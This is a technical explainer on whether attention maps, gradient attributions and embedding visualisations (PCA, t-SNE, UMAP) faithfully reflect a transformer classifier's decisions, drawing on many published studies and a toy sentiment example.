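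One remedy is to retrain the model on texts with the important words removed, so that inputs with missing words resemble its training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) lists the drawbacks: the result describes the retrained model rather than the one in use, and if accuracy does not fall, the map may have been wrong or the remaining words may have carried the same information. For example, a model can still classify a review that contains "dull" three times after one of them is removed.

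Another remedy is to replace important words with others that fit. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compares this with erasing words, inserting neutral tokens and blocking attention to the words. For an off-the-shelf version of Google's Gemma model, those three methods often produced inputs unlike the ones it normally receives, but fitting replacements kept the text normal. However, a replacement also adds new evidence, so changing "not" to "very" in the toy sentence would be a quite different test from changing it to "hardly".

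Unfamiliar inputs also make the scores easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a classifier a wrapper that detects cut texts and adjusts the output for them. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the wrapper left the classifier's F1 score at 58.2 but raised the comprehensiveness of its attention maps from 0.13 to 0.61. For randomly chosen words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65. A high score therefore means little unless the tester knows how the model treats incomplete texts.

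Erasure tests can still be useful for comparing maps of one model, because these problems affect every map in the same way. Random rankings are an essential baseline because they show how much the output changes just because part of the input is missing.

### Results for text classifiers

An early comparison, *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021), counted how often deleting a token changed the predicted label. It tested five kinds of network, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top, on five datasets. Deleting the token with the most attention changed the label in 5.4% or 8.4% of texts, depending on how the layer computed its weights. Ranking tokens by attention times gradient raised the figures to 8.2% and 11.7%. The gradient helped, but most labels stayed the same under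 either ranking, so this test reveals little about most individual texts.

They also changed the models, giving each word in the vocabulary a learned score that doesn't depend on context. With the simplest version, flips for attention times gradient rose to 11.8% and 14.0%, while those for plain attention fell to 4.3% and 7.3%. So a method can get better or worse when the model changes, even if accuracy stays about the same.

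In August 2025, Eggen and colleagues ran a broader comparison on BERT models fine-tuned for sentiment (SST-2 and IMDb) and news topics (AG News). They masked words rather than deleting them, repeated this for several shares of the text, and combined the scores. The table shows five of their rankings. SHAP estimates Shapley values by masking many combinations of words and measuring how the output changes.

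| Ranking | Comprehensiveness: SST-2, IMDb, AG News | Sufficiency: SST-2, IMDb, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070, 0.039, 0.020 | 0.279, 0.302, 0.296 |
| Attention from [CLS], averaged over heads and layers | 0.134, 0.133, 0.087 | 0.221, 0.237, 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152, 0.115, 0.086 | 0.191, 0.229, 0.201 |
| Attention from [CLS] times positive gradient | 0.227, 0.236, 0.144 | 0.153, 0.208, 0.170 |
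| SHAP | 0.219, 0.178, 0.163 | 0.149, 0.179, 0.160 |

Plain attention from [CLS] clearly beats a random ranking on all three datasets, so it contains information about which words matter. But it does clearly worse than the same weights multiplied by gradients. Grad-SAM and the method in the fourth row of the table differ mainly in which weights they include. Grad-SAM uses the whole attention grid, while the fourth-row method, which does better, uses only the grid's [CLS] row.

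Which method ranks best depends on the metric. On IMDb, attention times gradient ranks first on comprehensiveness, while SHAP ranks first on sufficiency. The order of plain attention and Grad-SAM also reverses between the two metrics. SHAP has some advantage in these tests because it computes its scores by masking words, as the tests do.

Eggen and colleagues suggest that plain attention does badly partly because the scores are based only on the output, while attention encodes relations between tokens. This is a fair defence of attention as a tool for studying models, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model classified a review as positive, because that question is about the output.

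Another comparison from 2025 shows how a test can become part of the method it evaluates. In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) explain a label by comparing each token's representations with those from texts that the classifier confidently puts in another class. They tested this on BERT with four sets of reviews, removing between 10% and 90% of the tokens. When they removed the most relevant tokens first, the average drop in probability was 1.30 times that of the best competing method. Their method makes many candidate maps per text, discards those that do poorly when each map's top tokens are deleted, and averages the rest. Some of the lead may therefore come from selecting maps with nearly the same test that later scores them. But the method also led by a factor of 1.34 when they removed the least relevant tokens first, a test that the selection doesn't target directly.

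Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, had already applied such selection to attention alone. They consider single heads and layers, averages and products, and four ways of turning a grid into one score per token. For BERT-base this makes 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 maps per text. Their method tries them all and keeps the one that does best in an erasure test, which removes tokens one at a time. They had first looked for one combination that worked best everywhere, but the results were inconclusive. If the best map comes from a different head for each review, no fixed attention view will be faithful for all of them. Attention supplies the candidate maps, but much of the chosen map's faithfulness comes from selecting it with the erasure test.

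### When the way of removing changes the ranking

The breast-scan study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026) kept the model and images the same and varied only the method of removing parts of each image. A vision transformer classified 116 test scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The researchers turned patches black or white, set them to the darkest value in the image, or blocked the model's attention to them. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

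| Ranking of patches | Black | Darkest value in the image | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine gradients with the patches' representations instead of with attention weights. When tested with black patches, all the methods appear to perform about as well as chance, probably because black patches sharply reduce the model's confidence wherever they are placed. Blocking attention separates the methods much better. Someone who tested only with black patches could conclude that none of these maps was worth showing.

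The study also tested how much of the gradient methods' lead comes from using the class label. Plain attention produces one map for all three labels, so the researchers averaged the gradient methods' maps over the labels to make the comparison fairer. With attention blocked, this worsened Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475 and that of rollout with gradients from 0.336 to 0.409. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and ordinary rollout 0.413. Plain attention was about as good as the best of the other methods at finding patches that matter for some label, and its main handicap was that it didn't show which label.

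The classifier was right on only 57% of the scans. A weak model can still have faithful explanations, but these rankings may not hold for a stronger one.

### Comparing failures with successes

An attention map can seem to explain an outcome when nobody has checked how often the same pattern occurs with a different outcome. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied prompts that tell a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer a question without using a certain word, usually the obvious answer. The model used the word anyway in 624 of 2,500 prompts. It had given more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of these failures and 92.6% of the successes, so this pattern alone doesn't explain why it failed.

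For prompts where the model strongly preferred the forbidden word, the average attention weight on that word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The output probabilities were more informative, as the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, lacked the comparison with successes, which Rana added in a correction. The weights are averages over heads, so a few heads could still behave differently in failures. But a prompt coloured by these averages would look nearly the same whether or not the model obeyed.

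Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used a different kind of control in *Attention Without Grounding*, a July 2026 audit of medical vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. They covered each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn and recorded how much this weakened the model's answer. If attention were faithful, covering the patches with the most attention would weaken the answer most.

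For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the rank correlation between the two was −0.10, −0.05 and −0.17. For Qwen3-VL it was −0.12. The intervals around these figures exclude zero, but correlations this weak are better read as no useful relationship than as evidence that attention maps highlight the wrong places. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. LLaVA-RAD had a correlation of +0.14 on the first set, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had hardly any effect for its attention to reflect.

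Methods other than attention also failed. In the MedGemma models, rollout, attention times gradient, and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input) all correlated negatively with the size of the effect.

As controls, Sadanandan and Behzadan used Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary image classifiers trained on chest X-rays. Both classifiers' maps matched radiologists' marks better than shuffled maps did, which suggests that the test can detect a good map. But the contrast with the language models is less sharp than they make it. One classifier's map placed 20.9% of its weight inside the marked areas, and the attention of one MedGemma version placed 21.4% there. On an insertion test, that classifier's map beat a random one by only 0.024, and the differences for the language models were no larger. Overlap with a radiologist's marks is also closer to a test of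 plausibility. The stronger evidence against the attention maps comes from covering the patches, and the audit reports no correlation from that test for the classifiers.

### Method, model and task together

The clearest case of one mechanism giving different results comes from speech. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, studied a classifier that detects fake voices, both synthetic speech and recordings played back through a loudspeaker. Its attention weights are spread over 13 layers of a speech model rather than over words. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention step and checked whether removing the layers with the most weight caused the most errors.

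For replayed recordings, the map was largely faithful, with a rank correlation of +0.62 (*p* = 0.03). For synthetic speech, with the same model, training and way of computing the map, the correlation was −0.28 (*p* = 0.35), which gives no reason to call the map faithful. It doesn't show that the map is unfaithful either, since both figures are imprecise with only 13 layers.

A further experiment suggests why the results differed. The attention step adds hand-designed acoustic measurements, such as the frequency profile of the recording. Removing its output raised the error rate on replayed recordings from 2.00% to 2.76%, but lowered it on synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. Attention could hardly explain the decisions about synthetic speech if the classifier did better without its output. The map was still stable when Won resampled the recordings, with an average correlation of 0.99 between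 maps, so getting the same map repeatedly is not evidence that it is faithful.

Jia and colleagues used a different task and removal method. They applied attention rollout to a vision transformer and Grad-CAM to three other image models. The models classified defect patterns on semiconductor wafers and, in a separate experiment, photographs of industrial products. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better.

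| Model and map | Wafers, pixels set to zero | Wafers, pixels blurred | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

Attention rollout ranks first by a wide margin in the first column, second to last in the next and last on the photographs. Blurring may leave part of a small defect visible, which would worsen the score of a map that had located it precisely. The change in ranking on the photographs may not be due to the task alone, because the training also differed and each model was trained only once.

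RISE hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes, without using the model's internals. Even this method's quality varied between datasets. On wafers it scored between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four models, better than any map in the table. On the photographs it scored between 0.66 and 0.94, and did worse than Grad-CAM on all three models that used it.

Faithfulness therefore depends on the method, the model and the task, and any measurement of it also depends on how the tester removes words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* also describes faithfulness as dependent on model and task. Some methods are still more likely to be faithful than others. In the text comparisons, adding gradients usually improved on plain attention. But a method that does well on film reviews may not be faithful on loan applications, so a developer has to test it on the classifier and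 texts in question, against a random ranking and with more than one way of removing words.

These tests give averages, so a map that scores well can still be wrong about a single review. For a text as short as "The plot was not boring", the developer can delete each word in turn and check whether the label changes.

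## Maps of token representations and what they say about a decision

An embedding map shows each representation as a dot, with similar representations placed as close together as possible. Attention weights describe how information moves between tokens, and a token's representation holds the information it has afterwards. A map of representations seems closer to the decision than attention weights are, because the final layer computes the label from a representation. But a representation in BERT-base has 768 numbers and a dot on a flat map has two, so the layout depends heavily on how a program reduces 768 numbers to two.

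### What the dots stand for

Some maps have one dot for each token of a single text. *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020) draws such maps for question answering, in which BERT receives a question and a passage and marks the answer in the passage. Users move a slider to see how the dots regroup from layer to layer. In the first layers, tokens cluster by topic, and in the middle layers names move close to their attributes. Later, the question's tokens cluster with the facts that support the answer, and in the last layers the answer separates from everything else. When BERT gave a wrong answer of the right type, the question's tokens had often clustered with the wrong fact.

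In extractive question-answering models, the output layer uses every token's representation, because the answer could begin or end at any token. In a sentiment classifier, it uses only the representation of [CLS]. A map of the last layer before the output for "The plot was not boring" would have seven dots, and the six other than [CLS] could be anywhere without changing the label. If "not" and "boring" are close together on that map, their closeness can't be a reason for the label, although closeness in an earlier layer might reflect one.

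exBERT's search for similar tokens can follow one token through the layers without a map. When Hoover and colleagues used it on the hidden verb "escape", the closest tokens at an early layer were mostly punctuation and words like "the". Verbs began to appear around layer 5, and from layer 6 they dominated. Because exBERT lists the neighbours instead of drawing them, it can compare all 768 numbers.

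A map of a whole dataset has one dot per text. For a BERT classifier, the natural representation to plot is the final one of [CLS], because the classifier computes the label from it. T3-Vis draws dataset maps and lets users colour the dots by label, prediction or confidence. Google's Embedding Projector, released in 2016, draws a map from any table of representations and lists a dot's nearest neighbours in the original space. Newer software mainly improves on these tools by handling more points. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that current programs can lay out tens of millions of points, and that viewers such as DeepScatter load them in a web browser on demand.

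### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the representations differ most. It subtracts the average representation from each one and looks for the direction with the greatest variance. Then it looks for the greatest remaining variance at right angles to that direction. The two directions become the axes of the map. In symbols, PCA computes

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^\top, \qquad z_i = \big(u_1\cdot(x_i-\bar x),\; u_2\cdot(x_i-\bar x)\big)$$

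where $x_i$ is a representation, $\bar x$ the average, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the two eigenvectors of *C* with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction, so dividing the two largest by the sum of all of them gives the share of the variance that the map keeps.

Suppose a classifier represents each review by two numbers, one for topic and one for sentiment, and a map has room for only one. Four reviews have these representations:

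| Review | Topic | Sentiment | Label | Position on a one-axis PCA map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −1 | negative | −10 |
| B | −10 | +1 | positive | −10 |
| C | +10 | −1 | negative | +10 |
| D | +10 | +1 | positive | +10 |

The classifier labels a review positive if its sentiment number is above zero and ignores the topic. The variance is 100 for topic and 1 for sentiment, so the first principal component is topic. This component keeps 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance but leaves out sentiment, which is all the classifier uses. On a map of this component, point A covers point B, and point C covers point D.

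On a PCA map, two dots are never farther apart than the representations they stand for. A wide gap is therefore real, but dots that overlap may be far apart in a direction the map leaves out. Real maps usually leave out much more than 1% of the variance. De Bodt and colleagues applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model, and the first two components kept 6.6% of the variance. For data on gene activity in mouse brain cells, two components kept 49.1%. They recommend printing each component's percentage on its axis, which at least lets readers see how much is missing.

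VisBERT fits PCA again for every text and every layer so that it can process new texts immediately. The axes for layer 5 therefore differ from those for layer 6, and which end of an axis points right is arbitrary. A dot can cross the screen between two layers even if the token's representation has barely changed. Users can compare distances within a layer, but not positions between layers.

### t-SNE

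t-SNE gives up most distances and tries to keep neighbours together. It first gives every pair of points an affinity, which is high for close neighbours:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The left-hand formula is a softmax, as in an attention head, so each point's affinities to the others sum to 1. The program sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that its affinities spread over roughly as many neighbours as the user specifies. This number is called the perplexity and is typically between 5 and 50.

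Next, the program puts the dots on the map in a starting arrangement and computes affinities $q_{ij}$ from their positions $y_i$, with a formula that falls off more slowly with distance:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}, \qquad \text{mismatch} = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The program then moves the dots in small steps to reduce the mismatch, until no small step reduces it further. Separating two neighbours increases the mismatch much more than putting two unrelated dots close together does. The final arrangement can depend on the starting one, because the program may stop at an arrangement that only large moves would improve.

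t-SNE does not rescue the sentiment of the four reviews. With a perplexity of 2, σ comes to about 10.2. Review B then gives 77% of its affinity to A, which has the same topic and the opposite label. D, the other positive review, gets 11.5%, and C gets 11.3%. The sentiment hardly affects these numbers, so it can hardly affect the map.

### UMAP

UMAP also starts from neighbours. As *UMAP* (2018) describes, the program finds the *k* nearest neighbours of each point and gives each of them a weight:

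$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two points and $\rho_i$ is the distance from point *i* to its nearest neighbour. The program chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of the *k* neighbours add up to $\log_2 k$. If the weight is *a* in one direction and *b* in the other, the link between the two points has weight $a+b-ab$, so weights of 0.5 and 0.4 combine to 0.7.

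The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. A text unlike anything else in the dataset is therefore linked to its nearest neighbour as strongly as two near-duplicates are linked to each other.

UMAP draws the map by pulling linked dots together and pushing each dot's random sample of other dots away, with both forces weakening until the layout settles. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP pulls harder than t-SNE, which makes its clusters tighter and more distinct. The empty space around a UMAP cluster is therefore partly a product of the method. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries.

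Users must choose *k* and a minimum distance between dots. A small *k* preserves fine detail but tends to break the data into pieces, while a large *k* shows the broad shape but averages out the detail. *UMAP* calls the minimum distance "essentially aesthetic", but a reader may well take tightly packed dots to mean very similar texts.

### Reading sizes, gaps and clumps

A map invites several readings, and how reliable they are depends on the method.

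| Reading | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two dots are close, so the texts are similar | Only along the two axes | Often, but the map also creates false neighbours |
| Two clusters are far apart, so they are very different | Yes, at least by the distance on the map | They are probably distinct, but the length of the gap means little |
| One cluster is wider, so its texts are more varied | Yes, along the two axes | No |
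| A dot is far to the right, so it has a lot of some property | Possibly, if someone can interpret the axis | No, the axes have no meaning |

The width of a cluster in a t-SNE map is unreliable because t-SNE adapts its neighbourhood size (σ) to the density around each point. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) used two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE displayed them at about the same size. *t-viSNE* (2020) reports the same effect for three clusters of different spread, and its tool shows the lost density through the colour or size of the dots.

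Distances between clusters in a t-SNE map depend on the settings. Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. Setting the perplexity to 50 reproduced these distances fairly well, while lower values made the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, no value they tried reproduced the distances. They also ran t-SNE on 500 random points in 100 dimensions, and a perplexity of 2 produced distinct clumps, although the data had no clusters. *UMAP* warns of the same effect, especially in small and noisy datasets, and compares it to seeing constellations among the stars.

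Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that the strength of a clustering can't be read from a t-SNE map. Adding the same amount to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, so the affinities and the map stay the same. Among the four reviews, two on the same topic are 2 apart and two on different topics are about 20 apart. After adding 10,000 to each squared distance, they are 100.02 and about 102 apart. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters and has a maximum of 1, falls from 0.90 to 0.02, but t-SNE would draw the same map for both sets of distances.

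This is an artificial change, but distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal, so real datasets can resemble the second case. Bergam and colleagues also see an advantage in ignoring a shared amount of distance, because doing so can filter out noise. The order of the neighbours is still right, but the reader can't tell whether the clusters are far apart or barely distinguishable. In their experiments, UMAP behaved similarly, though not identically.

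Even closeness on a map is only partly reliable. *Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map pieces of data analysis, ranks closeness first among the possible readings of its map and calls it reliable. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, are less optimistic. They treat a dataset as a network of neighbours and prove that for most networks, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and others apart grows with the number of points. They also cite an older result that nearly all networks of *n* points need at least *n*/15 ordinary dimensions, or 100 for 1,500 points, if a distance threshold is to recover all neighbours exactly. These results count every possible network equally, but film reviews are far from a random network, so a real map may do much better. De Bodt and colleagues suggest reporting the fraction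 of nearest neighbours that the map preserved, which measures how reliable closeness is on that particular map.

Running the program several times helps expose accidents of the layout, but agreement between runs is only weak evidence that a pattern is real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) finds that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the map is extremely stable even though it fits noise.

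### How often people misread them

These warnings are about a decade old and have had little effect. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis systems. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, and 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Most papers chose a suitable method for finding neighbours and clusters. Their choices were much worse for tasks that depend on distances, for which PCA is better suited, and most of the misuse involved t-SNE and UMAP.

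Jeon and colleagues note that people often explain a classifier with a map whose dots are coloured by class, treating the gaps between classes as evidence that the model tells them apart. t-SNE and UMAP can show how much classes mix, but they exaggerate the distance between classes that don't mix. A developer who shows such a map to a client is likely to make the classifier look more decisive than it is.

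Interviews with 12 researchers who use these methods suggest that the main cause is limited knowledge. Some regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism", since reviewers accept them without question. The appearance of the maps probably contributes. De Bodt and colleagues cite studies in which people treated the methods as black boxes and preferred maps that catch the eye, as those with clearly separated classes tend to do. In one of these studies, novices preferred gradual structures, while experts' preferences depended on the dataset.

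The problem may be smaller outside visual analytics. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. But it also finds that they frequently use maps to confirm hypotheses as well as find them, which can introduce bias with any method.

### From a map to a decision

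Even an accurate map that avoids all these mistakes can still mislead people about the classifier's decisions, because PCA, t-SNE and UMAP use only the representations, not the final layer.

The PCA map of the four reviews has two clear groups, one for each topic, but the classifier ignores topic completely. If B's topic changed from −10 to +10, its dot would cross the entire map and its label would stay the same. A reader who sees the groups could wrongly conclude that the classifier decides by topic. The classifier also gives A and B opposite labels, although a reader could conclude that it can't tell them apart because they share a spot on the map. Their positions don't reflect sentiment, so changing B's sentiment from +1 to −1 would flip its label without moving its dot.

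For the last layer of a real classifier with two classes, one can say exactly which differences matter. The logit is

$$z = w\cdot h + b$$

where *h* is the final representation of [CLS], *w* the difference between the two rows of the final matrix, and *b* a constant. Any change to *h* at right angles to *w* leaves *z* as it was. In BERT-base, that means one direction affects the label and the 767 directions at right angles to it have no effect. With ten topics, at most nine independent directions matter. A map may happen to include some of them, but nothing in the three methods makes sure of it.

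The four reviews are a bad case, and a map of a fine-tuned classifier will often look better. Fine-tuning pushes the two classes apart along *w*, so the label may well account for much of the variance in the last layer. In Li and colleagues' focus group on T3-Vis, some researchers expected it to be more useful for classification than for other tasks, because the texts tend to form better clusters. But Amil Merchant and colleagues found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) that fine-tuning mainly changes BERT's top layers, so a map of a lower layer largely reflects what BERT learned before it was trained on sentiment labels.

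A few unusual dimensions can also dominate a map. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel examined the dimensions of several transformers' representations. Often only one to three dimensions dominated the usual measures of similarity, and these were not the ones that mattered most for the models' behaviour. The four reviews illustrate the same problem, although the models in the study were not sentiment classifiers. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance before computing similarities largely corrected the problem. Rescaling would also make topic and sentiment count equally in the map of the four reviews, but the classifier does not weight them equally.

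### Information present and information used

Work on probing has shown that a model may not use everything its representations contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's representations. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019), the study behind VisBERT, uses probes alongside its maps to examine what each layer holds. It finds general properties of language in earlier layers and task-specific information in later ones. The probe results are better evidence for the phases than the maps alone, because a probe can use all the dimensions and its accuracy can be measured.

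But a successful probe shows only that the representations contain the information. Yonatan Belinkov makes this point in *Probing Classifiers* (2022), a survey of the method, and adds that a powerful probe may have learned the task on its own instead of revealing something about the model. For the four reviews, a probe for topic would be right every time, even though topic has no effect on any label. Naming a cluster on a map is much like probing, but with less data and no accuracy score.

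A model's representations can easily contain information the model does not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on tasks for which certain properties of the sentences were useless, yet probes could still recover these properties well above chance. A restaurant cluster on a map of sentiment representations is therefore unsurprising and is not, on its own, evidence of bias against restaurants.

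To find out whether a model uses a property, one has to remove the property and see how the model's predictions change. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction the probe relied on from the representations, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. Then they measured how much BERT's predictions of hidden words had changed. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on that property.

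Like erasure tests on words, the method may damage other information when it deletes many directions. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues compared their results with those from removing random directions. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, reduces the damage with a formula for the smallest change that hides a property from every linear probe. With either method, later layers may still recover the property nonlinearly. This isn't a concern for the final representation of [CLS], because only a linear layer follows it. A developer who finds a restaurant cluster there can remove the direction for topic and count how many labels change. No labels would change for the four reviews.

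### What the maps are good for

Maps are most useful for finding texts that someone should read. In Li and colleagues' case study of wrong topic labels, the researchers first selected one of the ten topics on a t-SNE map and filtered for wrong predictions. Errors far from the clusters of correctly classified texts were often the annotators' mistakes, so the model's label was arguably right. Errors inside those clusters more often pointed to a fault in the model, and the researchers could then concentrate on these. They confirmed the pattern by reading the texts, so t-SNE's distortion of distances didn't matter much.

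De Bodt and colleagues list similar successes from other fields, where maps revealed wrong labels, duplicated samples and, in a collection of abstracts, a cluster of retracted papers. Odd shapes can also expose processing errors. An elongated cluster, for example, may appear because someone left the sample numbers in the data. In each case, the map suggests where to look, and other evidence confirms the finding. De Bodt and colleagues advise against computing anything further from the two-dimensional positions or using a map to support a definitive claim.

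Researchers disagree about whether maps are good at finding outliers. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable, mainly because people in a user study were better at finding outliers with them than with PCA. Bergam and colleagues call t-SNE the wrong tool. They prove that on a finished t-SNE map of a large dataset, the gap between any one dot and the rest can't be much more than three times the width of the rest, however extreme the original point was. In practice, the gap rarely exceeded a fifth of that width.

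They also tested this on real data. In a set of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds separate, while t-SNE mixed them with the other records. They also added 1,100 distant outliers to RoBERTa representations of 2,225 BBC news articles, and t-SNE absorbed the outliers without weakening the clusters for the five topics. Adding 220 points in carefully chosen places halved the map's silhouette score.

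Both assessments can be right, since people may easily spot a dot that is visibly alone even if many other outliers are hidden inside clusters. A lone dot is therefore worth examining, but the dataset may still contain outliers if the map shows no lone dots. Measuring each text's distance to its nearest neighbours in the original space is a safer way to look for them.

Maps can also help with classes that a model confuses. If the dots of two topics mix, a developer can select the mixed region and read the texts. A table that counts how often the model confuses each pair of topics measures the problem better, but it doesn't show whether the confused texts have something in common. Clean separation is harder to interpret. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Classes are Not Clusters* that a single class can consist of several clusters and that several classes can share one. For example,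 positive reviews of films and of restaurants may form two clusters far apart, and the classifier may still classify both correctly.

### Maps built around the decision

If the question is about decisions, the final layer can supply an axis. For a classifier with two classes, a developer can plot

$$\text{horizontal} = w\cdot h + b, \qquad \text{vertical} = u\cdot\left(h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w\right)$$

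where *u* is the first principal component of what remains of the representations after removing the direction *w*. The horizontal position is the logit, so the decision boundary is a vertical line at zero and a dot's distance from it shows how confident the model is. For the four reviews, the horizontal axis is sentiment and the vertical axis is topic. All four dots are visible, and the line separates B and D from A and C. In BERT-base, such a map still leaves out 766 directions, but none of them can change the label.

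With more than two classes, the horizontal axis can be the difference between the logits of two of them, such as business and politics. The map then covers only the choice between those two, and a text whose actual label is sport will still appear on it even though neither class fits. The Embedding Projector also lets users define their own axes, so they can draw maps of this kind with little programming.

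When the final layer isn't available, or the map is of an earlier layer, some methods can use the class labels to find suitable axes. Linear discriminant analysis, which de Bodt and colleagues describe as a supervised version of PCA, finds directions in which the class averages are far apart compared with the spread within each class. Given the sentiment labels for the four reviews, it would find the sentiment axis. Using the correct labels shows what the representations could support, while using the labels the model predicts comes closer to showing what the model does.

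Supervised methods can show a separation between classes that isn't real. In 768 dimensions, some direction will normally split up to 769 texts perfectly, even if their labels were assigned at random. A developer therefore has to fit the axes on one set of texts and draw the map with another. Unsupervised methods don't have this particular problem, because they don't use the labels.

*DeepView* (2019), by Alexander Schulz, Fabian Hinder and Barbara Hammer, uses UMAP's layout method but changes the distances it works from. Two inputs count as far apart if the classifier's output changes on the way from one to the other. The tool then colours each spot in the background by the label the classifier would give there, to show the decision boundary. The background is an estimate because each spot on a flat map corresponds to many possible inputs.

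T3-Vis offers a simpler alternative that doesn't reduce representations to two dimensions. It plots each text by how confident the model was in the correct label during training and how much that confidence varied. Li and colleagues used the plot to find texts that the model consistently got wrong. Both axes can be explained in words, unlike those of a t-SNE or UMAP plot.

None of these maps shows which words determine a text's position. To find out, a developer has to change the text and plot it again. In the toy classifier, deleting "not" from "The plot was not boring" would move its dot across the boundary.

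## How non-experts read highlighted words

Faithful importance scores are useful only to people who can read them off the screen. In coloured text, a darker word has a higher score. *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (2026) describes a well-studied tendency to take darker colours for larger amounts, and people read a colour scale faster when it follows this convention. But someone who knows that darker means more important can still misjudge a particular word's importance. In two studies of people reading highlighted sentences, their judgements also depended on properties unrelated to the score, such as word length.

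### Rating words in random colours

For *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) recruited 50 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each person read 150 short sentences from English reviews. The words were highlighted in shades of red that supposedly showed how much each one had mattered to a sentiment classifier. For every sentence, participants rated how important one randomly chosen word had been to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

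A program gave every word a random shade, without using a classifier, and drew new shades for each participant. This separates the effect of a word's colour from the effect of the word itself. If "terrible" were always dark, nobody could tell whether its high ratings came from its colour or its meaning. With random shades, long words are on average no darker than short ones, so if long words get higher ratings, colour can't be the reason.

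Nobody can say that a given shade deserves exactly a 5, so the ratings have no right answers to compare them with. Schuff and colleagues looked instead for differences between words of the same colour. They used a statistical model called an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, which adds up the influences on a rating:

$$\text{score} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + \text{participant} + \text{sentence}$$

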